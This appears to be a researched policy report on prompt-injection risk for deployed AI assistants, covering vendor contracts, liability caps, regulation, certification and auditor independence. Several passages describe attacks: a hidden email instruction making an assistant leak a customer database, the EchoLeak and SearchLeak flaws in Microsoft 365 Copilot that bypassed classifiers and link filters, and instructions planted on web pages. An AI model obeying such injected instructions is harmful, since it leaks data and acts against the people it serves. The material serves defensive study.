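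The hosted terms also require the publisher to defend Mindgard if an outsider sues over the publisher's use of the service, including any test of a system that the publisher had no right to test. This matters because the assistant runs on AWS, which forbids customers to intentionally circumvent its safety filters, and a jailbreak test arguably does that. AWS also advises customers to test for prompt injection, so it probably doesn't object to ordinary tests, but the publisher would be wise to check first.

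Mindgard has a good reason not to promise complete results, since no finite test can rule out an attack that nobody has tried. That reason doesn't apply to accuracy, because a testing vendor could manually check the successful attacks it reports. It could also promise that it had run an agreed number of attacks against an agreed version of the system.

### What the guardrail and cloud contracts would pay

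Palo Alto Networks offers better terms in its February 2025 licence. It warrants that a subscription will materially meet its published specifications for the whole term, and it caps its liability at the greater of $1 million or the amount paid for the product. If the publisher paid $60,000 for its guardrail, the cap would be about 17 times the price.

The publisher would struggle to reach that cap. The company doesn't warrant that its products will protect against all threats, and the remedy for a breach of warranty is a correction or, failing that, a refund. To get damages, the publisher would need another legal ground, such as negligence. It would then have to persuade a court that the $800,000 it spent on its response and on compensation was a direct loss, because the licence excludes indirect losses. It would almost certainly have to bear the $1.2 million in lost sales itself. The cap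 doesn't apply to gross negligence, but the publisher is unlikely to prove that from one missed email.

An advertised detection rate would probably not help the buyer either. Palo Alto Networks defines its specifications as user manuals, data sheets and similar documents, and the licence replaces all earlier understandings. A buyer relying on a particular rate therefore needs to see it in one of those documents or in the contract.

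In its general agreement, updated in June, AWS (2026) promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their content but otherwise provides its services "as is". It doesn't warrant that content will be secure, and it excludes the value of that content from any damages. It caps its liability at what the customer paid over 12 months for the services that gave rise to that liability. If the publisher used Amazon's filter to check a million short inputs a month for prompt attacks, at $80 a month, it would have paid $960 in a year, less than a two-thousandth of its loss. A court might instead treat the whole of Bedrock as the service at fault, and the cap would then include what the publisher had paid for the model.

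Microsoft's standard agreement for online subscriptions, dated March 2019, has a similar cap, though many larger customers buy under other agreements. Microsoft warrants only that a service will meet its service level agreement. Service level agreements usually cover availability, so a filter could miss every attack without breaching the warranty. Microsoft gives no warranty for previews, which include its checks on tool calls and tool responses. Those checks are the most likely to catch an instruction hidden in an email.

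| Company | Main promise | Cap on liability | Losses excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, installed software | Matches specifications for 90 days | 12 months' fees | Reliance on results, lost business, lost data |
| Mindgard, hosted service | Reasonable commercial efforts | 12 months' fees | Reliance on results, indirect losses, lost data |
| Palo Alto Networks, subscriptions | Matches specifications for the whole term | $1 million or the amount paid, if greater | Indirect losses, including lost data and business |
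| AWS | Reasonable measures to help secure content | 12 months' fees for the services at fault | Indirect losses, lost profits, value of content |
| Microsoft, online subscriptions | Meets the service level agreement | 12 months' fees for the service | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost business information |

All four companies make an exception to their liability caps for claims that their products infringe someone's intellectual property. They defend the customer against such claims and pay the resulting judgments. Sellers probably accept this risk but refuse the risk of losses from attacks because they can check who owns the code they sell, but can't know what an attacker will write or what a customer's agent can reach.

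The model developer's obligations depend on how the publisher rents the model. If the publisher uses Claude through Bedrock, it also accepts Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under those terms, Anthropic promises not to train its models on the publisher's content, and the publisher must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The promise restricts Anthropic's own use of that content, so an attacker's theft of it wouldn't breach the promise. Microsoft sells some other developers' models under its own terms but classes the rest as non-Microsoft products, for which it accepts no liability.

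The publisher might even have to pay its suppliers. If readers sued AWS over the leak, the publisher would have to defend AWS and cover its losses, as far as the law permits, because the claim would concern the publisher's use of the service. AWS's liability cap doesn't limit that obligation. Legal duties that no contract can remove may change some of these results.

### How cloud companies assign prompt attacks

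Cloud companies publish "shared responsibility" documents that divide security work between themselves and their customers. Traditionally, the provider secures the buildings, machines and network, and the customer secures its own data and accounts. AWS's *Prompt injection security* applies this division to Bedrock and states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". AWS compares this to its database services, where it provides a secure engine and customers must prevent SQL injection in their own applications.

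That comparison has the flaw the NCSC identified. The parameterised queries that AWS recommends fix SQL injection but not prompt injection, so AWS is making customers responsible for preventing an attack that nobody knows how to prevent completely. The rest of its advice is more useful, especially giving an application as few permissions as possible. AWS also recommends its own guardrails, so it charges customers for one of the tools they need to meet the responsibility it gives them.

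Microsoft's documents are less consistent. *Shared responsibility in the cloud* makes Microsoft responsible for "platform-level safeguards" and customers accountable for reducing the risk of prompt injection. A more detailed page on AI divides systems into a platform, an application and its use, and generally gives each security task to whoever runs that part. It places jailbreak filters in the platform and the inspection of plugins and data connections in the application. If the publisher built its assistant on Microsoft's platform, Microsoft would be responsible for the jailbreak filter and the publisher for inspecting the printer's email. A Microsoft blog post instead labels protection against jailbreaks and similar attacks as shared between Microsoft and the customer.

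The division of responsibility also depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products such as Copilot because the customer then has less to secure. Customers who only rent computing infrastructure carry most of the responsibility for the content that flows through an AI system, according to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*. In that case the provider has to supply tools, but Oracle acknowledges that traditional web filters may not fully address prompt injection.

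Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) argues that it is still unclear who must fix flaws in agents, because a single flaw can involve several layers of software as well as the user's behaviour. It notes that early cloud customers faced the same confusion until the industry agreed on how to divide responsibility. The following month, CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition, published a five-layer framework that includes an example about responsibility for prompts. Such a framework could help the publisher work out who should have configured what, but it wouldn't change the caps in the publisher's contracts, which determine how much anyone has to pay.

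### Copyright protection that requires a filter

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against claims that the output of certain AI products infringes intellectual property. The current terms require, among other things, that the customer has not disabled or evaded the product's content filters or other safety systems. A customer that can configure those systems must also follow a separate list of mitigations.

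Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out rules, effective December 2023, for its Azure OpenAI service. A company that generates open-ended text must run the jailbreak part of Prompt Shields in blocking mode, along with a filter for copyrighted text. It must also instruct the model to avoid infringement, test the application for copied material, and keep the test report to show Microsoft if someone sues. Microsoft gives customers six months to adopt most new requirements.

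*Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a review by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that Microsoft last revised the list on 20 March 2026. The review confirms that mitigations for Azure OpenAI still apply but doesn't repeat them, so a customer should compare its settings with the live page. It also reports that companies building agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio lose the protection for output from an outside model, unless that model runs in Azure OpenAI and meets the same conditions. In June, Microsoft removed the reference to Copilot Studio's coverage from its main terms without announcing the change, although the coverage continued.

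The commitment covers intellectual property claims, not security breaches, so it would pay nothing towards the leaked database even if every required filter had been on. The jailbreak filter it requires is also the wrong one for an attack that arrives by email.

The condition still affects how companies use guardrails. If the jailbreak filter kept blocking authors' harmless messages, the publisher might want to switch it from blocking to annotating, but it would then lose the copyright protection. The testing requirement also creates demand for red teaming, but only for tests that look for copied text. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, expects few customers to meet all the conditions. Microsoft says early test versions of Azure features don't qualify.

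### Vendors that offer to pay

Some security companies back their products with warranties. Root Evidence, which sells a vulnerability scanner, claims to find every flaw that could cause financial loss and backs that claim with up to $5 million in coverage. Cysurance underwrites the warranty, and a customer can use it once in 12 months. However, the company's list of such flaws consists of CVEs, which are publicly catalogued flaws in particular software. An assistant's tendency to obey instructions in an email usually isn't in that catalogue.

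CrowdStrike, Sophos and SentinelOne have introduced warranties for customers whose systems they monitor, according to UnderDefense's *AI SOC Breach Warranty Guide* (2026). Such warranties typically pay up to $1 million after a breach. UnderDefense, itself a security vendor, thinks they began as marketing. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne have since bought companies that filter prompts, but the guide describes warranties on monitoring services and does not indicate that they cover a prompt attack on an agent.

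Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes an insurance-backed warranty that would suit guardrails better. An AI vendor promises a measurable level of performance in its contract, and the warranty pays if the product falls short. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reports that a group of reinsurers backs the warranty. A guardrail vendor could use it to promise, for example, at least 90% recall at a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%.

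No guardrail vendor or prompt-testing company is known to offer compensation when an attack gets through. To write a warranty that did, the vendor and customer would have to agree on a test of the guardrail. If they chose a static test set, the guardrail could pass while an adaptive attacker emptied the customer's database, and the warranty would pay nothing.

### Should deployers carry the loss?

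The best argument for leaving the loss with deployers is that they decide what an attack can reach. SRLabs' *AI Security* lists three things a prompt injection needs to cause damage: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. The publisher gave its assistant all three. It could have prevented this leak by limiting the assistant to looking up one reader at a time, or by stopping it from sending anything outside the company. SRLabs adds that the easiest way into the AI systems it has tested was usually an ordinary mistake, such as an account with too many privileges. The firm sells tests for such mistakes, but deployers do control those settings.

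Price is another reason. If a guardrail vendor had to pay for one $2 million leak in every 100 million checks, it would cost the vendor two cents per check, which is 250 times what Amazon charges to check a short input for prompt attacks. Cautious customers would then pay for the losses of careless ones, unless the vendor inspected each customer's permissions and adjusted its prices.

These arguments don't justify leaving the whole loss with the deployer. Lawyers and economists often recommend assigning a loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. By that rule, the deployer should bear losses caused by excessive permissions, and the vendor should bear those caused by a guardrail that performs far below its advertised rate, because customers can seldom measure the rate themselves. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of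 the leading developers, lists defence against prompt injection among developers' "ongoing work". With caps this low, a seller that neglects its part of the work may lose customers but will pay very little in damages.

A contract could make the deployer bear losses that narrower permissions would have prevented, and require the vendor to pay more than a refund if its product failed an agreed test on the customer's own traffic. Mindgard's hosted terms allow an order form to override a particular provision if it does so expressly, so a large customer could ask for such a clause without rewriting the whole agreement. Maria's publisher probably lacks the bargaining power, and would protect itself better by restricting what the assistant can export.

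## What do laws, standards and insurers require, and who counts as an independent auditor?

Few laws specifically require a company like Maria's publisher to test its assistant against prompt attacks or to install a guardrail. The newest AI laws mostly apply to the developers of the largest models and the makers of systems that help with sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire. Customers and insurers make more detailed demands of deployers, and some want to see a certificate.

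The table lists the main duties in AI laws. A large frontier developer is a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Law | Who must comply | What it demands | Who may do the work | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that build them | Resistance to attacks | Usually the company itself | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
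| EU AI Act, largest models | Developers | Documented adversarial testing | The developer or outsiders | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | The developer decides | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework | The developer decides | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A published framework and an annual audit | An independent third party does the audit | January 2028 |

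### High-risk systems and large models in the EU

Article 15, the AI Act's cybersecurity rule, applies only to high-risk systems, so it would cover the publisher's assistant if it ranks job applicants but not if it only sorts mail. A publisher that built the high-risk version would count as its "provider", the Act's term for a company that puts a system into service under its own name. The article requires such a system to withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which would seem to cover an instruction hidden in a CV.

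The article doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or the number of attempts to test. Providers also assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, so the rule creates less work for outside testers than vendors might hope.

The rule was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches its applicant-ranking agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty for years.

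Article 25(4) applies to the vendors themselves. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes it as a general duty on anyone who supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, also names AI models. *Recital 88*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, mentions model testing and evaluation, so the duty seems to cover testing services as well as guardrails.

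This duty could weaken contract terms that forbid customers to benchmark a guardrail. A publisher that must make its system resist attacks needs to know how many attacks the filter catches, and a vendor that stops it from finding out does little to help it comply. But the article leaves the details to the two companies, so a small customer may again have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Before the amendment, the article exempted free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 25.4*.

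Since August 2025, developers of the largest models have had stricter duties under Article 55 to attack their own models, document the tests and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The postponement did not affect these duties, and ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the EU's AI Office would take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 as planned. A developer's own staff may do the testing, although the EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. Article 55 concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so a developer could comply without testing whether its model books unwanted sales calls.

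The EU rule that comes closest to requiring a guardrail took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans systems designed to make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, it also covers systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly make such images because they lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". A developer might meet this standard with a filter, training or both. The word "effective" is hard to apply because many safeguards that stop known attacks fail against reworded ones. Regulators will have to decide how determined an attacker a safeguard must withstand.

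### Can a guardrail be a defective product?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when the software runs in the cloud, and lets injured people claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into a product and the component makes that product defective, the component's maker is also liable.

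A guardrail can be such a component. Suppose a company sells an assistant that controls home boilers, with another vendor's guardrail built in. An instruction hidden in an email gets past the guardrail, the assistant turns off a safety device, and the owner is hurt. The owner could claim from the company and, if the guardrail was defective, from its vendor. The attacker's part in the injury wouldn't reduce what either owes the owner, and neither could use a contractual liability cap to avoid paying.

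The owner would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. No known filter catches every attack, so one missed email would probably not prove a defect. The case would be stronger if the vendor had advertised a 98% detection rate and the guardrail caught 6% of ordinary attacks.

Neither the publisher nor its readers could have claimed under the directive after the leak of 50,000 customer records. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the publisher. The directive covers injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of personal data that isn't used for work, but the attacker only copied the readers' addresses, and a breach of privacy alone doesn't give rise to a claim. A testing vendor that delivered a clean report faces even less risk of a claim, because a one-off report is probably neither a product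 nor a component of one.

### What American states ask of developers

California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate. Earlier drafts of New York's law included a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, left it out.

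Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. This makes published promises about testing more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, and a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, such as a deployer that gave an agent too many permissions.

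Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315). Cooley (2026) sees it as a possible next phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what developers previously only reported about themselves. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

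The audit section doesn't require the auditor to attack anything. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will try to jailbreak each new model before release, the auditor would check whether they did, what they found and who approved the release. The developer could have complied even if the attacks were too weak to reveal much.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

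The New York and Illinois laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The publisher's leak cost $2 million, one five-hundredth of that amount. So these laws give developers a reason to build classifiers like Anthropic's to catch weapons questions, but much less reason to buy filters for indirect injection.

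### What is left for deployers

The RAISE Act won't directly regulate most New York businesses, but it may lead their customers and suppliers to ask more questions about risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Airia, which sells AI management software, tells companies that the duties in Illinois "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement" and that they need systems to produce "audit-ready documentation" automatically. Some developers may add terms to their contracts, but the Illinois audit examines the developer, and the Illinois Act doesn't require deployers to buy such software.

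Older laws probably matter more to the publisher. If it is in the EU or Britain, data protection law requires it to match its security to the risk and, where appropriate, to test regularly whether its safeguards work. A regulator investigating the leak could ask why an assistant that read strangers' emails could also export the customer database. The law doesn't specifically require red teaming or a guardrail, so the publisher could also answer by showing that it had restricted the assistant's access.

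### Guidance and certificates

Guidance from NIST and OWASP is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks and possible defences. OWASP's list of risks for language model applications recommends filters, narrow permissions and simulated attacks. Neither sets a pass mark, and deployers that follow them choose and pay their own testers.

An outside auditor can certify a company to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, after examining how the company manages risk. LRQA notes that the standard doesn't prescribe how to check that safeguards work, and suggests AI penetration testing for this. LRQA sells that testing, but its description of the standard is fair.

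AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, includes testing with attacks. It was created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the applicant's controls. AIUC itself runs the recurring technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The applicant pays, as with most certificates. BSI, the British standards body, is one of the accredited auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate.

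AIUC-1 calls for tests of resistance to prompt attacks at least every three months. It also calls for outside experts to test separately, every quarter, whether an agent's tool calls exceed its authority. These tests would cover Maria's calendar. The standard's other provisions include limits on which tools an agent may use, monitoring, and automated input filters. AIUC-1 therefore covers much of what vendors sell, but a deployer can set up the tool limits without buying a guardrail.

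Some of AIUC's wording is looser than a buyer might expect. It sorts controls into what a company "should" do and what it "may" do. Installing an input filter is a "should", while periodically checking the filter's accuracy, delay and false positives is a "may". On its own, this wording would let a company satisfy the filtering requirement with a filter that hardly works. The quarterly attacks on the whole agent ought to reveal such a filter, unless the model resists those attacks without its help.

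According to AgentCertified, an unsigned website and so a weak source, an agent undergoes more than 5,000 simulated attacks before AIUC issues insurance. If an agent resisted 5,000 independent attacks of one kind, that kind of attack would probably succeed less than 0.06% of the time. That result would be much weaker evidence that the agent could resist an attacker who adapts.

### Insurers as testers

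Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance mostly covers injuries and property damage, so the publisher's leak would more likely come under a cyber policy. The publisher would have to check whether that policy pays when its assistant sends out data in response to an email, since no one broke into a computer in the usual sense.

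A customer can lose coverage because of a false statement to its insurer, as well as through an exclusion. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The two companies then agreed to cancel the policy. If an insurer asked about guardrails, a deployer could lose its policy in the same way by claiming to screen every tool call when its gateway let some through unscanned.

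Requirements specific to prompt attacks still appear to be rare. The clearest example comes from AIUC, which the podcast Security & GRC Decoded describes as a company that both certifies and insures agents. *AIUC-1*, another podcast's page on Zeno.FM, argues that insurance through Lloyd's of London changes auditors' incentives because it gives the tester a stake in the losses.

An insurer loses money if it passes too many risky agents, which is a good reason to trust its tests more than a vendor's. For example, an insurer that charges $40,000 a year to cover a leak that would cost $2 million makes money only if the chance of a leak is below 2% a year. If it passes an agent with a 5% chance of a leak, it can expect to lose $60,000 a year, whereas a tester paid only a fee loses nothing except perhaps its reputation. This argument works only if the tester bears the losses, so AIUC's incentive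 is weaker if the insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims and AIUC mainly earns fees for certificates and policies. AIUC also has no financial reason to look hard for harm that the policy excludes.

### How an audit differs from a vendor's test

An audit is meant to convince people outside the company, while a security vendor's test mainly helps the company fix problems. The table compares the Illinois audit and AIUC-1 certification with an ordinary vendor test.

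| | Illinois audit | AIUC-1 certification | Vendor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer's compliance and internal controls | One agent and the controls around it | Whatever the customer orders |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Production code, configuration and logs | Usually what goes into the system and what comes out |
| Evidence | Generally accepted auditing standards; no attacks required | Records, plus attacks at least quarterly | Attacks that the vendor chooses |
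| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | A certificate | Often nothing without the vendor's consent |
| Liability for error | No special rule in the audit section | The certificate is no guarantee; insurance is separate | Usually capped at a year's fees |

Of the three, the Illinois auditor gets the best access, and only its report must be published by law, but it may never attack the model. The testing vendor attacks the system directly, but often without seeing how it works inside, and the customer may not be allowed to share what it learns. AIUC-1 combines both kinds of evidence but is weak on publication, because someone who sees only the certificate can't tell how many attempts the attacker had or how close the agent came to failing.

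AIUC writes that neither certification nor assurance should imply "a guarantee of safety", and that a supplier's certificate doesn't show whether a customer has configured the product safely. It also discloses that it profits when companies adopt third-party assurance.

### May a firm test what it also protects?

Illinois forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only things like shares and loans, a company could audit a developer that buys its guardrail. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the rule as allowing no financial interest other than payment for the audit. A continuing guardrail contract would probably disqualify the vendor under that reading.

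The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley compares with the Illinois law, has a clearer rule for audits of large online platforms. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The Act also bans fees that depend on the result.

Financial auditors face similar limits. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including the design of financial information systems. An auditor that built a system has a reason not to find fault with it, as does a guardrail vendor that tests its own filter.

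Under such a rule, Check Point could use its testing product, Lakera Red, to help a customer repair an agent that Lakera Guard protects, but couldn't present the result to outsiders as an independent audit. Promptfoo couldn't audit OpenAI under any reading of the Illinois Act, because OpenAI owns it. The Act wouldn't clearly stop Promptfoo from auditing Google, although Google is unlikely to give a competitor's subsidiary access to its files.

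AIUC separates some of these jobs by having outside firms examine the controls. But it also writes the standard, accredits those firms, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells insurance. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, its investors include Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. Many agents AIUC might certify run on Anthropic's models. His stake may be small, and there is no sign that it has influenced a result. The auditors also work closely with their clients. Sensiba describes applicants working with the auditor throughout the process to "identify gaps". Auditors ordinarily point out gaps, but one that also designs the fix will later be checking its own work.

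There is a case for tolerating some conflicts of interest among auditors. Few people can attack a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for developers or vendors. A firm that protects a system may know where it is weak, which makes its tests more useful for repairs. A strict independence rule could leave developers with auditors who are not very good. Illinois tries to avoid this by requiring auditors to have experience with technical safety experts. A sensible compromise would let firms test the systems they protect as often as they like, but any result that outsiders are meant to rely on would have to come from a firm that does no other business with the company being tested.

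### Useful demand, or demand for certificates?

A small publisher can't make a vendor prove how good its product is, but a standard that many large customers demand can force vendors to take the same tests. Illinois also requires developers to show an outsider material that they would never give a customer. Because AIUC-1 tests the whole agent, a deployer can get credit for removing an unnecessary permission, which wouldn't change an advertised detection rate.

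The first objection to AIUC-1 is that companies can prepare for the test without making their agents safer. One group sells preparation that includes 209 tests a company can run before the official ones (*Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*). This is useful if the company fixes the underlying weaknesses, for example by restricting a tool. If it only trains a filter to recognise those 209 attacks, the agent will look safer than it is. A certifier that competes for customers also has a reason to use weak attacks, which are easy to pass. Zeno.FM's page claims that nobody can turn AIUC-1 into a cheap commodity because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't, but passing means little if the attacks are weak. Insurance reduces the incentive to keep them weak only to the extent that the certifier pays for its mistakes.

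Certificates also go out of date. AIUC recommends a new assessment whenever a company changes the model, the system prompt, the tools or the permissions. Developers sometimes release new models weeks apart, so a deployer that upgrades promptly could be running a model that the last quarterly test did not cover. If many companies rely on the same few certifiers, they may also miss the same weaknesses, a problem AIUC calls "correlated false confidence".

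Requirements seem easier to justify when they call for evidence than when they call for a product. A company can meet a requirement to install an input filter by installing a poor one. It is harder to meet a requirement to show how often an agent exceeded its authority, in how many attempts and on which version, without making the agent safer. A publisher that receives a supplier's certificate can ask for those figures, which the supplier should already have if it passed the tests.

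## Does buying these products make a system more secure?

A product can block many attacks without making the system safer, because harm also depends on how often people attack and what a successful attack can reach. Filters probably reduce losses from crude attacks. In direct comparisons, limits on what an agent may do have generally protected systems better than filters have, but the strictest limits also stop the agent from finishing much of its work.

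### How a good filter can double the loss

The loss a deployer can expect from prompt attacks in a year is

expected loss = attacks × share that get through × damage per success

Suppose Maria's publisher receives 100 malicious emails a year, 2% of them get through, and each successful attack costs $5,000. The publisher then buys a filter that cuts the share getting through by 80%. Reassured, it connects the assistant to its customer database, and each successful attack now costs ten times as much.

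| Situation | Share that get through | Damage per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, calendar only | 2% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Filter, calendar only | 0.4% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Filter, database connected | 0.4% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| No filter, database connected | 2% | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The publisher's expected loss has doubled, even though the filter works as promised. A filter that stops a share r of otherwise successful attacks reduces expected loss only if the damage per successful attack grows by a factor of less than 1 / (1 − r). That limit is 5 for this filter and 1.33 for one that stops a quarter of otherwise successful attacks.

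The last row shows that if the publisher was going to connect the database anyway, the filter saved it $80,000 a year. Buying the filter made things worse only if it led the publisher to connect the database. Even then, the publisher would come out ahead if the connection saved $30,000 of staff time, because the expected loss rose by only $10,000, though the publisher probably thinks its expected loss has fallen.

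It is still a conjecture that deployers behave this way. The benchmarks and incident reports discussed below measure software, not what buyers do once they feel safer. Economists have long argued about the same effect in road safety. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, but later researchers mostly found a smaller effect than he did.

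*Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, names lack of confidence in security as a primary reason many AI pilot projects never reach production. Red Hat gives no figures, but if it is right, a product that raises confidence will lead companies to connect more agents to more systems, whether or not the confidence is justified.

### What attackers have planted on the web

The formula requires the number of attacks a deployer faces, which few deployers know. The largest count so far covers web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from a public web archive, with matches checked by hand or in groups. The search found confirmed instructions to AI systems, hidden or visible, on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

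Most of the instructions had purposes other than theft. Site owners had planted about four-fifths of those found in the web archive, often to keep AI companies from using their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. Around 1,500 of the full set were meant to improve or damage somebody's reputation.

The planted instructions were also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Even simple pattern rules can catch text that varies so little. But the researchers found the instructions by searching for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an attacker who avoided those phrases. The study therefore shows that there are many crude attacks, but it doesn't establish that most attacks are crude. It also doesn't cover email, which is what Maria's assistant reads.

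Models already ignored most of these instructions. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise a page. Compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, such as the markings that separate headings from comments, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A deployer can make that change without buying anything. A filter that caught all of these instructions would then prevent at most about one successful attack in every 100 attempts, though that could still matter to a company whose agents read millions of pages.

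### Two leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Filters have also failed in a product that many companies use. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, send a company's internal data to an outsider. The employee didn't have to click anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

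*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists three protections that Microsoft had running at the time: a classifier for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule about which sites the page could load content from. Aim's researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

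Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product. "Weaponized" is too strong, because the only people known to have used the attack were the researchers who reported it. The classifier still has some value, since it would have flagged a cruder version of the email, according to the same account. But the case shows that skilled attackers can defeat several layers of defense by working on them one at a time.

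In June 2026, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes a second Copilot flaw that could expose emails, meeting details, company files and login codes after one click on a link. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The Next Web points out that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft has fixed the flaw and that nobody is known to have exploited it.

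Only one of SearchLeak's three parts was specific to AI. The other two were conventional web flaws, which a company could miss if it spent its whole testing budget on prompts. The attack could reach only data that the person who clicked was allowed to see, so restricting employees' access would have reduced the loss. ThaiCERT advises administrators to reassess access permissions and to watch for unusual links and outgoing connections.

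Both cases support testing. Outside researchers found serious flaws before any known criminal did, and Microsoft fixed them for every customer at once. However, both products were already in use. The evidence for testing before release comes mostly from developers that retrain their models on what their own tests find, as OpenAI does. A deployer's test can have the same benefit, but only if somebody acts on the report. If the publisher learns that a hidden instruction can trigger bookings and changes nothing, the test has not made its system more secure.

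### When the protective software is the way in

A guardrail or gateway is also one more program to defend. A gateway is an especially attractive target because it usually holds the keys to an organisation's accounts with model developers. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, had three serious security failures and a worrying logging error in 2026.

In March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM. The company responded with a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In the same month, it found that a customer's own guardrail could expose keys even if it blocked everything it was meant to block. If the guardrail returned the whole request, the logs could include the customer's keys in readable form, and administrators and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them.

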